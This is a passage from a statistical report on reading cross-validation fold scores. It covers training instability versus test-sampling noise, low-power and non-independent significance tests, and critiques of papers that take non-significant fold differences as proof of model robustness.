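Eve and colleagues write the variance of a score as the sum of two parts. With S for the score on a fold, $\hat f$ for the fitted model and $a(\hat f)$ for that model's true accuracy,

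$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid\hat f)\big]}_{\text{test-sampling noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(a(\hat f)\big)}_{\text{training instability}}.$$

Test-sampling noise arises because a fold is a small sample of the photographs the model could have been tested on. Training instability is the real variation in accuracy between fitted models, and it is the source of variation relevant to whether an algorithm is stable.

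In the skin example, test-sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of √10.56, or about 3.2 points. The five scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, slightly less than one would expect from five classifiers with identical true accuracy. If the true accuracies varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected standard deviation of the scores would rise from 3.2 to 3.4 points, a change too small to detect with five scores.

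The chi-square test makes the same comparison. Dividing χ² by its degrees of freedom gives the ratio of the scores' observed variance to the variance expected from sampling noise, here 6.5/10.56 = 0.62. A value near or below 1 means that sampling noise is enough to explain the spread, but it does not rule out instability.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the two parts by training the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The image classifiers learned to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, with 60,000 runs for each length of training. The language models, two sizes of BERT, learned to recognise paraphrases, with 1,000 runs for each size.

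| Training | SD of test accuracy (points) | Estimated SD of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-base, paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For fully trained image classifiers, differences in test score between runs were almost entirely luck. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. But for BERT-large, nearly all of the variation in test scores came from real differences between the trained models.

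The spread of test scores does not show how much true accuracy varies. BERT-base's test scores varied more than those of the briefly trained image classifiers (0.80 points against 0.56), but its true accuracy varied less than half as much as theirs. Jordan's runs also all shared one training set and one test set. Cross-validation folds change both, which adds sampling noise from the choice of test items and instability from the choice of training items.

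Jordan's results also count against the last step of the inference, from a stable model to one that will work elsewhere. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their true accuracy varied little on photographs from the same collection, with a standard deviation of about 0.034 percentage points. It varied more than seven times as much on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same kinds of object, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points.

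### A robustness test in a study of mpox

Zhao and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a neural network, to distinguish photographs of mpox from photographs of similar diseases, mainly chickenpox and measles. They take p above 0.05 from a t-test as a sign that a model is robust, and p below 0.05 as a sign that it is not. They report results for five folds and write "p > 0.05" under every column, including running time. They then say these p-values show that the results are "statistically significant", although a p-value above 0.05 means the opposite.

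They give no value of t, no degrees of freedom and no exact p-values, and they do not say what the t-test compared. There are a few possibilities:

- They may have compared one fold with another. With one score per fold, that is impossible.
- They may have compared the five scores with their own mean. The numerator of t is then the mean minus itself, so t is always 0 and p is always 1. Fold scores of 10%, 50% and 90% would pass this test.
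- They may have compared the five scores with the result of their earlier single split, where recall was 95.69%. For recall this gives p of about 0.26 (author's own calculation, treating the folds as independent). That is a real test, but it asks whether the average fold differs from the earlier result, not whether the folds differ from each other.

The published table contains enough information for a more suitable test. The folds probably held about 593 images each, a fifth of the 2,964 in the dataset. If "recall" here is an average over both classes, weighted by class size, it equals accuracy. On those assumptions, whole numbers of errors reproduce all five published figures to two decimal places:

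| Fold | Published recall (%) | Errors in about 593 images (author's own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.78 | 25 |
| 2 | 96.46 | 21 |
| 3 | 94.77 | 31 |
| 4 | 97.30 | 16 |
| 5 | 97.30 | 16 |

A chi-square test over all five folds gives p of about 0.10. Comparing only folds 3 and 4, with 31 errors against 16, gives p of about 0.026. These two folds differ the most of the ten possible pairs, so the standard Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by ten, to about 0.26. These p-values are the author's own calculations and treat the images as independent. The verdict under Zhao and colleagues' rule therefore depends on the comparison chosen. The model counts as robust over all five folds, not robust on folds 3 and 4, and robust again after the correction.

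Under this rule, the amount of data can also change whether a model counts as robust. Suppose the folds had been ten times larger, with the same percentages of errors. The chi-square value would be ten times larger too, and p would be far below 0.001. The model would then count as lacking robustness, even though its error rates had not changed.

Even the 0.10 is doubtful, because the 2,964 images came from only 228 photographs. Zhao and colleagues made 13 images from each photograph by cropping, rotating, blurring, brightening and similar edits. They describe doing this before dividing the data at random, and the error counts suggest that the five folds also came from the enlarged set. If so, the training set for a typical test image would have contained nine or ten other versions of the same photograph. This leakage would help the model similarly in every fold, so a comparison between folds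 could not detect it.

### A fold variance of 0.0001

Some papers leave out the test and rely on a small variance. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SMMF*, trained a network to tell high-grade from low-grade bladder cancer on MRI scans. They ran ten-fold cross-validation to demonstrate "stability and generalization", and took the small variance of the ten accuracy scores, 0.0001, as demonstrating both.

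A variance of 0.0001 looks tiny because accuracy is measured from 0 to 1, and variance squares deviations that are already small fractions. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which most readers would consider large, gives a variance of only 0.0025. The ten scores in the paper range from 92.04% to 96.02%, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points (calculated here from the published scores). The network made twice as many errors on the worst fold as on the best.

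All ten scores match whole numbers of errors in folds of 176 images, with 110 errors in total. If the images are independent, sampling noise alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, more than the 1.3 observed. The chi-square test gives p of about 0.89. These are the author's own calculations and assume ten equal folds of the 1,760 images. Ten classifiers with the same true accuracy would usually have produced more widely spread scores. With a little luck, any reasonably stable classifier with 94% accuracy would produce about this much variance in folds of 176 images, so the low variance can't be credited to the network's design.

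Here too the images were not independent, because all 1,760 came from 316 scan slices from 138 patients. A fold of 176 images therefore gives far less information about new patients than one image from each of 176 patients would.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MultiV_Nm*, repeated the whole cross-validation ten times for a model that predicts where RNA molecules carry a particular chemical mark. The standard deviation of the model's AUC was below 0.01, and they conclude that it has "strong robustness" and generalises well "under different data distributions". But the ten repeats only reshuffled one dataset, so they did not test the model on a different data distribution.

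In the same paper, Bai and colleagues also tested the model under changed conditions. The chemical mark occurs on four kinds of RNA building block, and they trained the model on one kind at a time and tested it on each of the others. A model trained on a single kind performed best only on that kind, while training on all four together gave good results on each. This experiment is much better evidence about changed conditions than the small standard deviation between folds, and it shows a limit that could not be seen from the folds.

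### What fold scores can reveal

Fold scores are still worth reading because they can show that an algorithm sometimes fails to learn. If fold 5 of the skin example had scored 60% instead of 85%, sampling noise could not plausibly explain the low score. The problem would be obvious without a test, and the chi-square test would give a p-value far below 0.001.

Eve and colleagues trained the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, using 3,000 reviews for training. XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher on an individual split, but its training occasionally failed, and the resulting very low scores pulled its average slightly below BERT's. Over 50 repetitions of the experiment, comparing the models on a single split gave the correct ranking by average score only 24% of the time. Averaging over 20 random splits raised that to 56%.

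Even with extra test data, a single split gave the right order in at most 18% of runs. More test items measure one fitted model more precisely, but that model was usually a successful XLM-RoBERTa, so repeated training was needed to reveal the failures.

This is an argument for cross-validation as a check on stability, but it has limits. Twenty splits still gave the wrong order in 44% of runs. Five folds are less likely to catch an occasional failure. If one training run in 20 fails, all five folds will succeed 77% of the time, and all 20 splits 36% of the time (author's own calculation, treating the runs as independent). Eve and colleagues found the failures by looking at averages and the distribution of scores, not by using a significance test. When they applied significance tests within a single cross-validation run, the tests detected differences between algorithms far less often than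 the averages ranked them correctly.

How much the failed runs matter depends on how the model will be used. A company like the blood-cell instrument maker in Dietterich's example needs only one good classifier, so it can discard a failed run and may reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa. A company like the one in his e-mail example, which trains a new filter for each customer without anyone checking the result, should care about average performance across runs.

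### When the folds do differ significantly

By Zhao and colleagues' rule, a p-value below 0.05 means that a model lacks robustness. That inference is no safer than the opposite one.

Chance is the first explanation to consider for a significant difference between folds, especially when researchers compare every pair. With five folds of equal expected accuracy, at least one of the ten pairs will differ significantly about 29% of the time (author's own calculation, using the normal approximation and treating the folds as independent). Similarly, *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials* warns that one or two significant results are almost inevitable when a trial has 20 or more baseline variables.

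The difference may also be real but too small to matter. With 10,000 items in each fold, accuracies of 88% and 89% differ significantly (p is about 0.03), but few people would call a classifier fragile because its accuracy varied by one percentage point.

Another common cause is that the items are not independent. Suppose each fold of 100 skin photographs contained ten photographs of each of ten patients, and the researcher correctly kept each patient's photographs in one fold. If the results for two photographs of the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, the sampling variance of a fold score is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the chi-square test assumes. The test would then be significant in roughly 60% of runs, even if all five classifiers were equally accurate (author's own calculation, using a normal approximation). The folds would differ because some patients are harder to diagnose than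 others and each fold has only ten patients.

The p-value cannot distinguish these causes from a failed training run or a failure to shuffle the data, but other records often can. The researcher can look at the photographs in the weakest fold, check whether the errors come from a few patients, and see from the training log whether the network learned normally. The researcher can also retrain on the same fold with a new random seed. If the score recovers, the first training run was probably at fault, and if it stays low, the cause is more likely to be in the photographs.

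## How often does a test with few folds miss a real difference?

When the researcher compared algorithms A and B on five folds, A led by an average of 2 points, with p about 0.09. Suppose A really is 2 points better and its lead has a standard deviation of 2 points across folds, as it did in the example. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times with fresh photographs, the paired t-test would be significant only about 40% of the time. Anyone who reads p above 0.05 as "no difference" would be wrong the other 60% of the time.

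The power figures in this section treat the folds as independent, so they overstate the power of a test that keeps its false positive rate at 5% despite the overlap between training sets. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same assumption in 97% of the 210 studies they examined.

### What determines power

Because a paired t-test uses only the differences within pairs, its power analysis is the same as for a test on a single sample, as UCLA OARC's *power analysis for paired sample t test*, a university software guide, explains. The calculation needs the true mean difference δ, the standard deviation σ of the differences, the number of folds k and the significance level. Only the ratio δ/σ matters, not δ and σ separately, and this ratio is called the standardised difference. If the differences are normal,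 the power is

$$\text{power}=P\big(|T_{k-1}(\lambda)|>t_{\text{crit}}\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{k},$$

where $T_{k-1}(\lambda)$ follows the noncentral t distribution, the distribution of the t statistic when there is a real difference.

Having few folds reduces power in two ways. It makes λ smaller, and it raises the critical value that t must exceed, because the test has to estimate σ from only a few differences. The table shows what a two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs for 80% power, a common target when planning a study.

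| Folds | Critical value of t | Standardised difference needed | Lead needed with 100 photographs per fold | Lead needed with 500 photographs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 3.26 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.00 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

The fourth column assumes that σ is 2 points. With five folds, A would need a true lead of 3.4 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. A true lead of 1 point would give a significant result only 14% of the time.

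The size of σ depends largely on how many items each fold contains. If the two fitted models disagree on a share q of items, and each fold has n items, sampling noise alone gives

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{q-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

If two models disagree on 4% of photographs, the true lead is 2 points and each fold has 100 photographs, σ is 2.0 points. Folds of 400 photographs would halve σ, and the test would then have 80% power to detect a lead of 1.7 points. Training instability also adds to σ, and larger folds do not remove that part.

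Splitting the same data into more folds helps much less. Ten folds of 50 photographs give twice as many differences as five folds of 100, but each difference is noisier, with a σ of about 2.8 points. The lead needed falls only from 3.4 to 2.8 points (last column). Adding still more folds would not bring it below about 2.5 points, because there are still only 500 photographs.

A stricter significance level also reduces power. At the 0.01 level, the chance of detecting A's 2-point lead with five folds falls from 40% to 13%.

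A t-test can still be used on very few observations. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, ran simulations with five observations or fewer and found no objection in principle. The paired version was feasible when the two scores in each pair were highly correlated. In the skin example, if the scores of A and B had varied as much but been uncorrelated across folds, σ would have been 5 points instead of 2, and the power to detect a 2-point lead would have been 11%.

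### Tests that cannot reach significance

Some tests can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level with five folds, however large the difference. The most common example is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives its lowest p-value when one algorithm wins on every fold. If the algorithms perform equally well, each fold is like a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way with probability 2/32. The exact two-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.0625. The minimum is 0.25 with three pairs of scores, as *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) notes, and 0.031 with six pairs, the fewest that can reach the 0.05 level.

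In *Mamba-based state-space modeling with window attention for explainable multi-class gastrointestinal disease diagnosis*, the new model beat an established one on all five folds, by 3.5 to 5.5 points. The paired t-test gave p = 0.0005 and the two-sided Wilcoxon test gave 0.0625. The paper also reports a one-sided Wilcoxon p-value of 0.031 and counts it as significant. A one-sided test is fair if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the scores. Even then, 0.031 is the lowest p-value the test can give with five folds, and a lead of a hundredth of a point on every fold would have produced it too. *Explainable AI for phishing URL detection* states this limitation and treats the value only as a sign that one model won every time.

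*HSV-Net*, a study of software that outlines nodules on lung scans, avoids the problem by listing the differences. Its model beat the closest rival on all five folds, by 1.2 to 2.1 points on a measure of overlap with the correct outline. The paper explains the limit of 0.0625 and does not claim the differences are significant. *CyberShield analytics* describes the limit as a property of the test, "not evidence of an absent effect".

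The limit can still mislead researchers who know about it. *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* lists 16 Wilcoxon comparisons between models on two datasets, with p-values from 0.19 to 1. It explains that none could have been significant with five folds, yet it then says that this confirms the differences are within the range of sampling variability between folds. The differences may well be within that range, but the tests cannot confirm it because they would have been non-significant however large the differences were.

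McNemar's exact test has the same limit, except that it depends on the number of discordant items instead of folds. Five discordant items that all favour one model give p = 0.0625, so the test needs at least six to reach the 0.05 level (five for the mid-p version). Good models often disagree on too few items to reach this minimum. If two classifiers disagree on 4% of photographs, a fold of 100 will contain fewer than six discordant photographs about 79% of the time, and the exact test then cannot be significant.

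The Wilcoxon test can reach significance with eight pairs, but it still misses many real differences. Oh applied it to pairs of leading models on public leaderboards, with datasets or subjects as the units. On a speech-recognition leaderboard with eight datasets, 9% of the pairs differed significantly, compared with 75% on a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects. The average standardised difference between models was fairly similar, at 0.40 for speech and 0.53 for general knowledge, so much of the gap in significant results probably comes from the number of units. Oh also says that having only eight datasets limits statistical power.

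### Two folds of one model

The test for two independent proportions, which can compare two folds of a single model, also has low power, in this case because each fold contains few photographs. Suppose training is so unstable that the classifier tested on fold 1 has a true accuracy of 90% and the one tested on fold 2 has a true accuracy of 80%. The second makes twice as many errors, a difference most doctors would want to know about. With 100 photographs in each fold, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the observed gap must be almost 10 points to be significant. Since the true gap is 10 points, the test detects the instability only about half the time.

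A researcher looking for instability would not know in advance which two folds to compare. Five folds make ten pairs, and testing them all with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.005 for each. This protects against false alarms, but it cuts the power to detect the difference between the 90% and 80% classifiers from about 51% to 20%. Reaching 80% power would take about 340 photographs per fold, compared with 200 without the correction.

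The correction therefore makes it easier to pass a robustness test that requires every p-value to be above 0.05. A researcher can make real instability harder to detect by testing more pairs and correcting for them, or by using smaller folds.

### How much evidence a non-significant result provides

Power determines how far a non-significant result should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader is choosing between two hypotheses: that there is no difference, and that there is a difference of a stated size. If there is no difference, a test at the 0.05 level will be non-significant 95% of the time. If the difference exists, the test will be non-significant with probability 1 − power. By Bayes' rule,

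$$\text{odds of no difference after the test}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{0.95}{1-\text{power}}.$$

With 20% power, the multiplier is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a 50% probability of no difference to only 54%. With 80% power, the multiplier is 4.75 and the probability rises from 50% to 83%. With 95% power, the multiplier is 19 and it rises to 95%. A non-significant result is therefore good evidence against a difference of a given size only if the test would very probably have detected a difference of that size.

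For A and B, with 40% power to detect a 2-point lead, a non-significant result raises the probability of no difference from 50% to 61%. For the two unstable classifiers tested with the Bonferroni correction, it raises the probability to about 55% (0.995 replaces 0.95 in the formula). A Wilcoxon test on five folds leaves the probability at 50%, because the test cannot be significant at the 0.05 level whether or not the classifiers differ.

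Even odds overstate the probability of no difference, because two different learning algorithms hardly ever have exactly the same expected accuracy. The useful question is therefore usually whether the difference is large enough to matter, which equivalence tests are designed to answer.

### Why power calculated from the result adds nothing

The power in that formula has to be for a difference chosen independently of the results, such as the smallest that would matter to a doctor. Some researchers instead calculate the power of their test as if the difference they observed were the true one. Statisticians call this observed power. The argument is that if observed power is high and the result is not significant, there is probably no difference.

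Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this argument can never work. They counted 19 applied journals that had published articles in favour of power calculations after the experiment, and at least two that asked for them as a matter of policy. But the p-value completely determines observed power. For a one-sided test on a normal mean with known variance,

$$\text{observed power}=1-\Phi(z_\alpha-z_p),$$

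where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, $z_\alpha$ is the cut-off for significance and $z_p$ is the observed test statistic. A result exactly at the cut-off has an observed power of 50%, and a non-significant one always has less. High observed power with a non-significant result, the combination that the argument requires, therefore does not occur in this test.

Observed power also rises as the p-value falls. In a two-sided normal test, p = 0.06 corresponds to an observed power of 47%, and p = 0.50 to about 10%. Anyone who treats higher observed power as stronger support for "no difference" would have to conclude that p = 0.06 supports it more than p = 0.50 does, even though the smaller p-value is stronger evidence of a difference. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

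Their criticism also applies to power calculated for a difference chosen in advance, if the calculation replaces a look at the data. In their example, the observed mean of 2 has a standard error of 1.0255 and just misses significance. The test had 97.4% power to detect a true mean of 4, so the odds formula implies that a non-significant result favours zero over 4 by a factor of more than 30. But the observed mean is halfway between the two, so the data fit both equally well. The formula goes wrong here because it uses only the fact that the result was non-significant, not how close it came to significance. It is useful for planning an experiment, or for judging a paper that reports only "p > 0.05". Someone who has the data should look at the confidence interval, which here runs from −0.01 to 4.01 and contains both zero and 4.

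Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), an article on a website about statistical power in psychology, defends some power calculations made after a study. It points out that researchers often plan a new study using the effect estimated in an old one, and that the resulting power estimate is just as uncertain as observed power. In one example, the observed effect gives a power of 65%, but the confidence interval for that effect allows anything from 6% to 99%. The article also argues that power estimates from many studies together can reveal selective publication. However, it agrees with Hoenig and Heisey on how to interpret a single non-significant result.

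### A standard deviation from five folds is imprecise

Researchers who skip the test and report a small standard deviation between folds face a similar problem. Five scores give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary. If the scores are independent and normal, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

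where s is the observed standard deviation and the two χ² values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For five folds, these limits are about 0.6 and 2.9 times s. With ten folds they are still 0.7 and 1.8 times s.

*PalmNeXt* reports a standard deviation of 2.29 points over its five validation accuracies and describes this as relatively small and as confirming the model's robustness. The interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points. All five accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers in folds of 600 images, for which sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. At the lower end of the interval, then, the training would be almost perfectly stable, and at the upper end it would be very unstable. A chi-square test, which uses the number of images as well as the five scores, gives p of about 0.03. By the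 rule that p below 0.05 means a lack of robustness, this model would fail. (These are the author's own calculations from the published accuracies, treating the images and folds as independent.)

### A study that could not rank its best models

Barua, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *CogD-ML*, interpret this kind of result much more carefully. They surveyed 352 people in Bangladesh, most of them students, and trained eight classifiers to predict from the answers who was likely to buy products promoted on social media. In five-fold cross-validation, a support vector machine had the highest mean accuracy, at 87.8%. Logistic regression had 87.5%, four other models had between 86.1% and 86.9%, a random forest had 84.1% and a single decision tree had 77.3%.

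Barua and colleagues compared the support vector machine with each of the other models, using paired t-tests on the five fold accuracies. Only the decision tree differed significantly (p = 0.02). The random forest was 3.7 points less accurate than the support vector machine (p = 0.08). They write that 352 respondents and five folds are enough to separate a weak model from the rest but not to rank the leading ones. They do not conclude that the other models are equally good, and they call the support vector machine "a representative rather than a superior model".

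Confidence intervals support their caution. The support vector machine's lead over the random forest could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 8.1 points, and its lead over a neural network from about −3.6 to 7.0 (author's own calculations from the published means and t values, treating the folds as independent). Either model could be several points worse than the support vector machine, but the random forest could also be slightly better and the neural network more than 3 points better.

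The p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence against the decision tree than it appears, because Barua and colleagues made seven comparisons and a Bonferroni correction would raise the value to 0.14. They call the tests descriptive, partly because the training sets overlap. But the tree's mean AUC was low, at 0.66, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for the other models. A classifier that always answered "likely to buy" would also have been more accurate than the tree, since 82.1% of respondents counted as likely buyers.

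The paper is less cautious about stability. It ranks the models by the inverse of their standard deviation over the five folds and treats this as an indication of robustness. Logistic regression ranks well, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points against 2.6 for the support vector machine. But with five folds, two equally stable models would show a ratio of standard deviations at least that large about 16% of the time (author's own calculation, assuming independent normal scores).

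Barua and colleagues examined one source of instability more directly by training some of the models with eleven random seeds and testing them on the same 71 respondents each time. The neural network's accuracy ranged from 79% to 93%, a much larger spread than the gaps between the leading models in cross-validation.

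## Why are fold scores not independent, and what does the resampled t-test get wrong?

The paired t-test on algorithms A and B treated the five folds as independent, although they all came from the same 500 photographs. Sharing data makes the test find a difference too often when none exists. It also weakens non-significant results, even though an over-sensitive test might seem to make them more trustworthy.

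### How much data the folds share

With k equal folds, each training set contains k − 1 of them, and any two training sets have k − 2 in common. The shared fraction of each training set is therefore

$$\frac{k-2}{k-1},$$

which is 75% for five folds and 89% for ten.

The folds are also linked because each test fold is training data for the other classifiers. The 100 photographs in fold 1 test one classifier and help to train the other four. This link remains even with two folds, when the training sets don't overlap.

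Dietterich illustrates the second link with the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. Suppose a dataset with a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another is split into two folds. If the whole small cluster lands in one fold, both scores are lower, because the model trained without the small cluster gets all of it wrong and the other model wrongly matches some cases from the large cluster to it. If the small cluster divides evenly between the folds, both scores improve, so the two scores rise and fall together even though the training sets do not overlap.

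The same thing happens when we compare two algorithms. Suppose the 500 skin photographs include a few misleading ones, such as healthy skin under a red lamp, that confuse B much more than A. Every training set will contain most of them, so B will do worse on nearly every fold. Another 500 photographs might include none, and B would then do as well as A. A's lead on five folds is not five independent confirmations, because the same few photographs may have influenced all of them.

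How strongly the fold scores are related depends on the algorithm. A classifier that labels every photograph "healthy" does not use its training data, so its fold scores are independent if the photographs are. An algorithm that is strongly affected by a few unusual training items can have closely related scores.

### The resampled t-test

The resampled t-test, which Dietterich described in 1998 as the most popular test in machine learning, has even more overlap. Researchers split the dataset at random into a training set and a test set, typically two-thirds and one-third, then trained and tested both algorithms. They repeated this about 30 times with new splits and ran a paired t-test on the differences between the two algorithms' scores.

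In the resampled t-test, the test sets overlap as well as the training sets. With 300 items and 100 in each test set, two test sets share about 33 items on average. Thirty splits produce 3,000 test results for each algorithm, but these come from only 300 items, each tested about ten times.

Dietterich measured the false positive rates of this test and four others by simulation. His two algorithms had the same overall accuracy, but algorithm A made few errors on one half of an imaginary population and more on the other, while B did the reverse. He drew many datasets from this population, simulated each algorithm's errors at random, and counted how often each test found a significant difference.

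The resampled t-test had a much higher false positive rate than the other tests, and the rate rose with the number of splits. A random dataset rarely contains exactly equal numbers from the two halves, and any imbalance gives one algorithm a small lead. With more splits, the test estimates this accidental lead more precisely, until it becomes statistically significant.

In a design of this kind, the false positive rate rises with the number of splits, even when the data and algorithms stay the same. Suppose each dataset has 300 items, with 100 in each test set, and each algorithm errs on 5% of one half of the population and 15% of the other. The false positive rate is then about 11% with 30 splits, 24% with 100 and 66% with 1,000 (author's own calculation, using a normal approximation). Dietterich concluded that the resampled t-test "should never be used".

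His first simulation did not model the effect of overlapping training sets, so he ran a second set of experiments with two real algorithms, C4.5 and nearest neighbour, on three classification tasks. The algorithms were not equally accurate, so he weakened the better one on each task until their average accuracies matched. On two tasks he gave nearest neighbour a poor measure of similarity, and on the third he made C4.5 give wrong answers at random.

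In these experiments, only the paired t-test on ten cross-validation folds exceeded the intended 5% false positive rate, by up to a factor of two. Dietterich also checked the dependence directly on a letter-recognition task. The differences on two folds of the same dataset were significantly correlated, while those on folds from separate datasets were not. He called his conclusions tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three datasets.

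### How correlation affects the standard error

Random folds are exchangeable, so the k differences all have the same expected value μ and the same variance V, and every pair of them has the same correlation r. If r is not negative, each difference can be written as

$$d_i=\mu+c+e_i.$$

Here c is the chance deviation that all the folds share because they come from the same dataset, and it has variance rV. The term $e_i$ is the chance deviation specific to fold i, and it has variance (1 − r)V. The red-lamp photographs contribute to c.

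Averaging over the folds reduces the fold-specific luck, because good and bad luck partly cancel. It does nothing to c, which is the same in every fold. The variance of the mean difference is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=rV+\frac{(1-r)V}{k}=V\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

The t-test estimates this variance from the sample variance s², which measures how far the folds lie from their own mean. Subtracting the mean removes c, so s² averages only V(1 − r). The test divides that by k and gets (1 − r)V/k, which leaves out the term rV altogether. The true variance exceeds the test's average estimate by a factor of

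$$1+\frac{kr}{1-r}.$$

With five folds and a correlation of 0.2, the true variance of the mean is 0.36V, but the test's estimate averages 0.16V. The true variance is 2.25 times that average, so the usual standard error is too small by a factor of √2.25 = 1.5. The next table gives this factor and the resulting false positive rate for several correlations, assuming normally distributed differences and a 0.05 significance level.

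| Correlation between folds | Standard error too small by a factor of (5 folds) | False positive rate (5 folds) | Standard error too small by a factor of (10 folds) | False positive rate (10 folds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 9% | 1.45 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 14% | 1.87 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 1.77 | 19% | 2.30 | 35% |

Even a small correlation matters, because averaging leaves it untouched while reducing everything else.

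For A and B, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the standard error from 0.89 to 1.34 points and p from 0.09 to 0.21. The interval would run from −1.7 to 5.7 points instead of −0.5 to 4.5.

Dietterich noticed the same pattern while investigating why the t statistic was sometimes too large. In his synthetic data, overlap made the variance of the differences only slightly too small. The bigger problem was that the mean difference was occasionally a very poor estimate, as happens when c is large.

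### What the spread between folds conceals

The formula for the sample variance also applies to the fold scores of a single algorithm. Their observed variance averages V(1 − r), whereas the variance would be V if the researcher collected a fresh dataset for each score. With r = 0.2, the observed standard deviation is about 11% too small. With r = 0.8, it would be less than half the correct value, and the folds would look consistent because the models shared so much data.

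Because the training sets overlap, differences between folds understate training instability. Suppose the true accuracies of classifiers trained on separate sets of 400 photographs would have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is quite unstable. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share most of their photographs, so the true accuracies of the five classifiers might have a correlation of 0.75. Only a quarter of the 9 points of variance, or 2.25, would then appear as differences between folds. Adding the sampling variance of 10.56 from the skin example gives an expected standard deviation between folds of about 3.6 points, compared with 3.2 for a perfectly stable algorithm. Across fresh datasets, the standard deviation would be 4.4 points.

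Positive correlation therefore produces false positives when a researcher compares two algorithms, because the average difference is less certain than the test assumes. It has the opposite effect when a researcher compares the folds of one model, because it makes the scores more alike and a significant result less likely. This makes it easier to get the p above 0.05 that a paper might treat as a sign of robustness.

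### Why one cross-validation run cannot measure the correlation

The correction would be easy if r were known, but a single run contains almost no information about it. Zeng and colleagues explain that there are three unknowns, μ, V and r, but the fold differences provide only two useful quantities, their mean and their sample variance. The sample variance estimates the product V(1 − r), and many combinations of V and r give the same product.

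For A and B, the sample variance was 4. The following three possibilities all lead one to expect that value:

| Correlation r | Variance V | Standard error of the mean difference | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.89 points | −0.5 to 4.5 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.34 points | −1.7 to 5.7 points |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.19 points | −4.1 to 8.1 points |

A researcher can't tell from the five differences which row is right. Calculating the correlation between fold 1 and fold 2 would take many pairs of scores from many datasets, and one run provides only one pair. Dietterich could measure it because he repeated the experiment on many datasets. The researcher has seen only one value of the dataset's luck, c, and can't estimate from it how much c varies between datasets. Repeating the cross-validation on the same photographs gives the same c again.

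Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved more generally that no formula based on the errors from a k-fold run gives the correct variance on average for every population. Any replacement for the t-test's formula that uses the same errors will therefore also be wrong on average for some populations.

The theorem applies only to formulas that work universally, so it does not rule out one that is correct under an added assumption about r, or a deliberately cautious one that tends to overestimate the variance. Nadeau and Bengio's corrected resampled t-test makes an assumption about the correlation, while a newer method, SHARP, changes how the data are split so that it can estimate the correlation. But Bengio and Grandvalet report that simple estimators that ignore the correlation can "grossly underestimate" the variance, and they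 confirmed this in numerical experiments.

### How common the mistake is

Researchers have known about the problem since the 1990s, but most published tests still ignore it. Zeng and colleagues searched highly cited journals for biomedical papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare predictive models. Of 1,875 papers that compared models, 54% did not clearly report a significance test or a confidence interval. After further exclusions, mostly for unclear methods, 210 papers described a test on fold results well enough to judge. In 204 of them, the test assumed independent folds, and it was most often a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

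The team includes several of its own earlier papers among those that made the mistake. It also stresses that an invalid test does not make a finding false. The average cross-validation score remains a sound estimate if there is no leakage, and a large enough difference may still be significant under a better test.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the frequency of the mistake changed over time or differed between fields. They found no significant trend over time (p = 0.63) and no significant variation between fields (p = 0.07), and concluded that the practice has "neither declined over time nor varied meaningfully across scientific fields". This comes close to the mistake this report is about, which is treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Only six of the 210 papers took the dependence into account, which is too few to reveal anything except a very strong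 pattern. The proportion that ignored it was 84% in neuroscience and 100% in three other fields. Four of the six exceptions were therefore in neuroscience (author's own calculation), so that field may well be doing better.

### How often the tests give false positives

To measure false positive rates, Zeng and colleagues needed pairs of models with equal expected performance on realistic data. They built them as follows:

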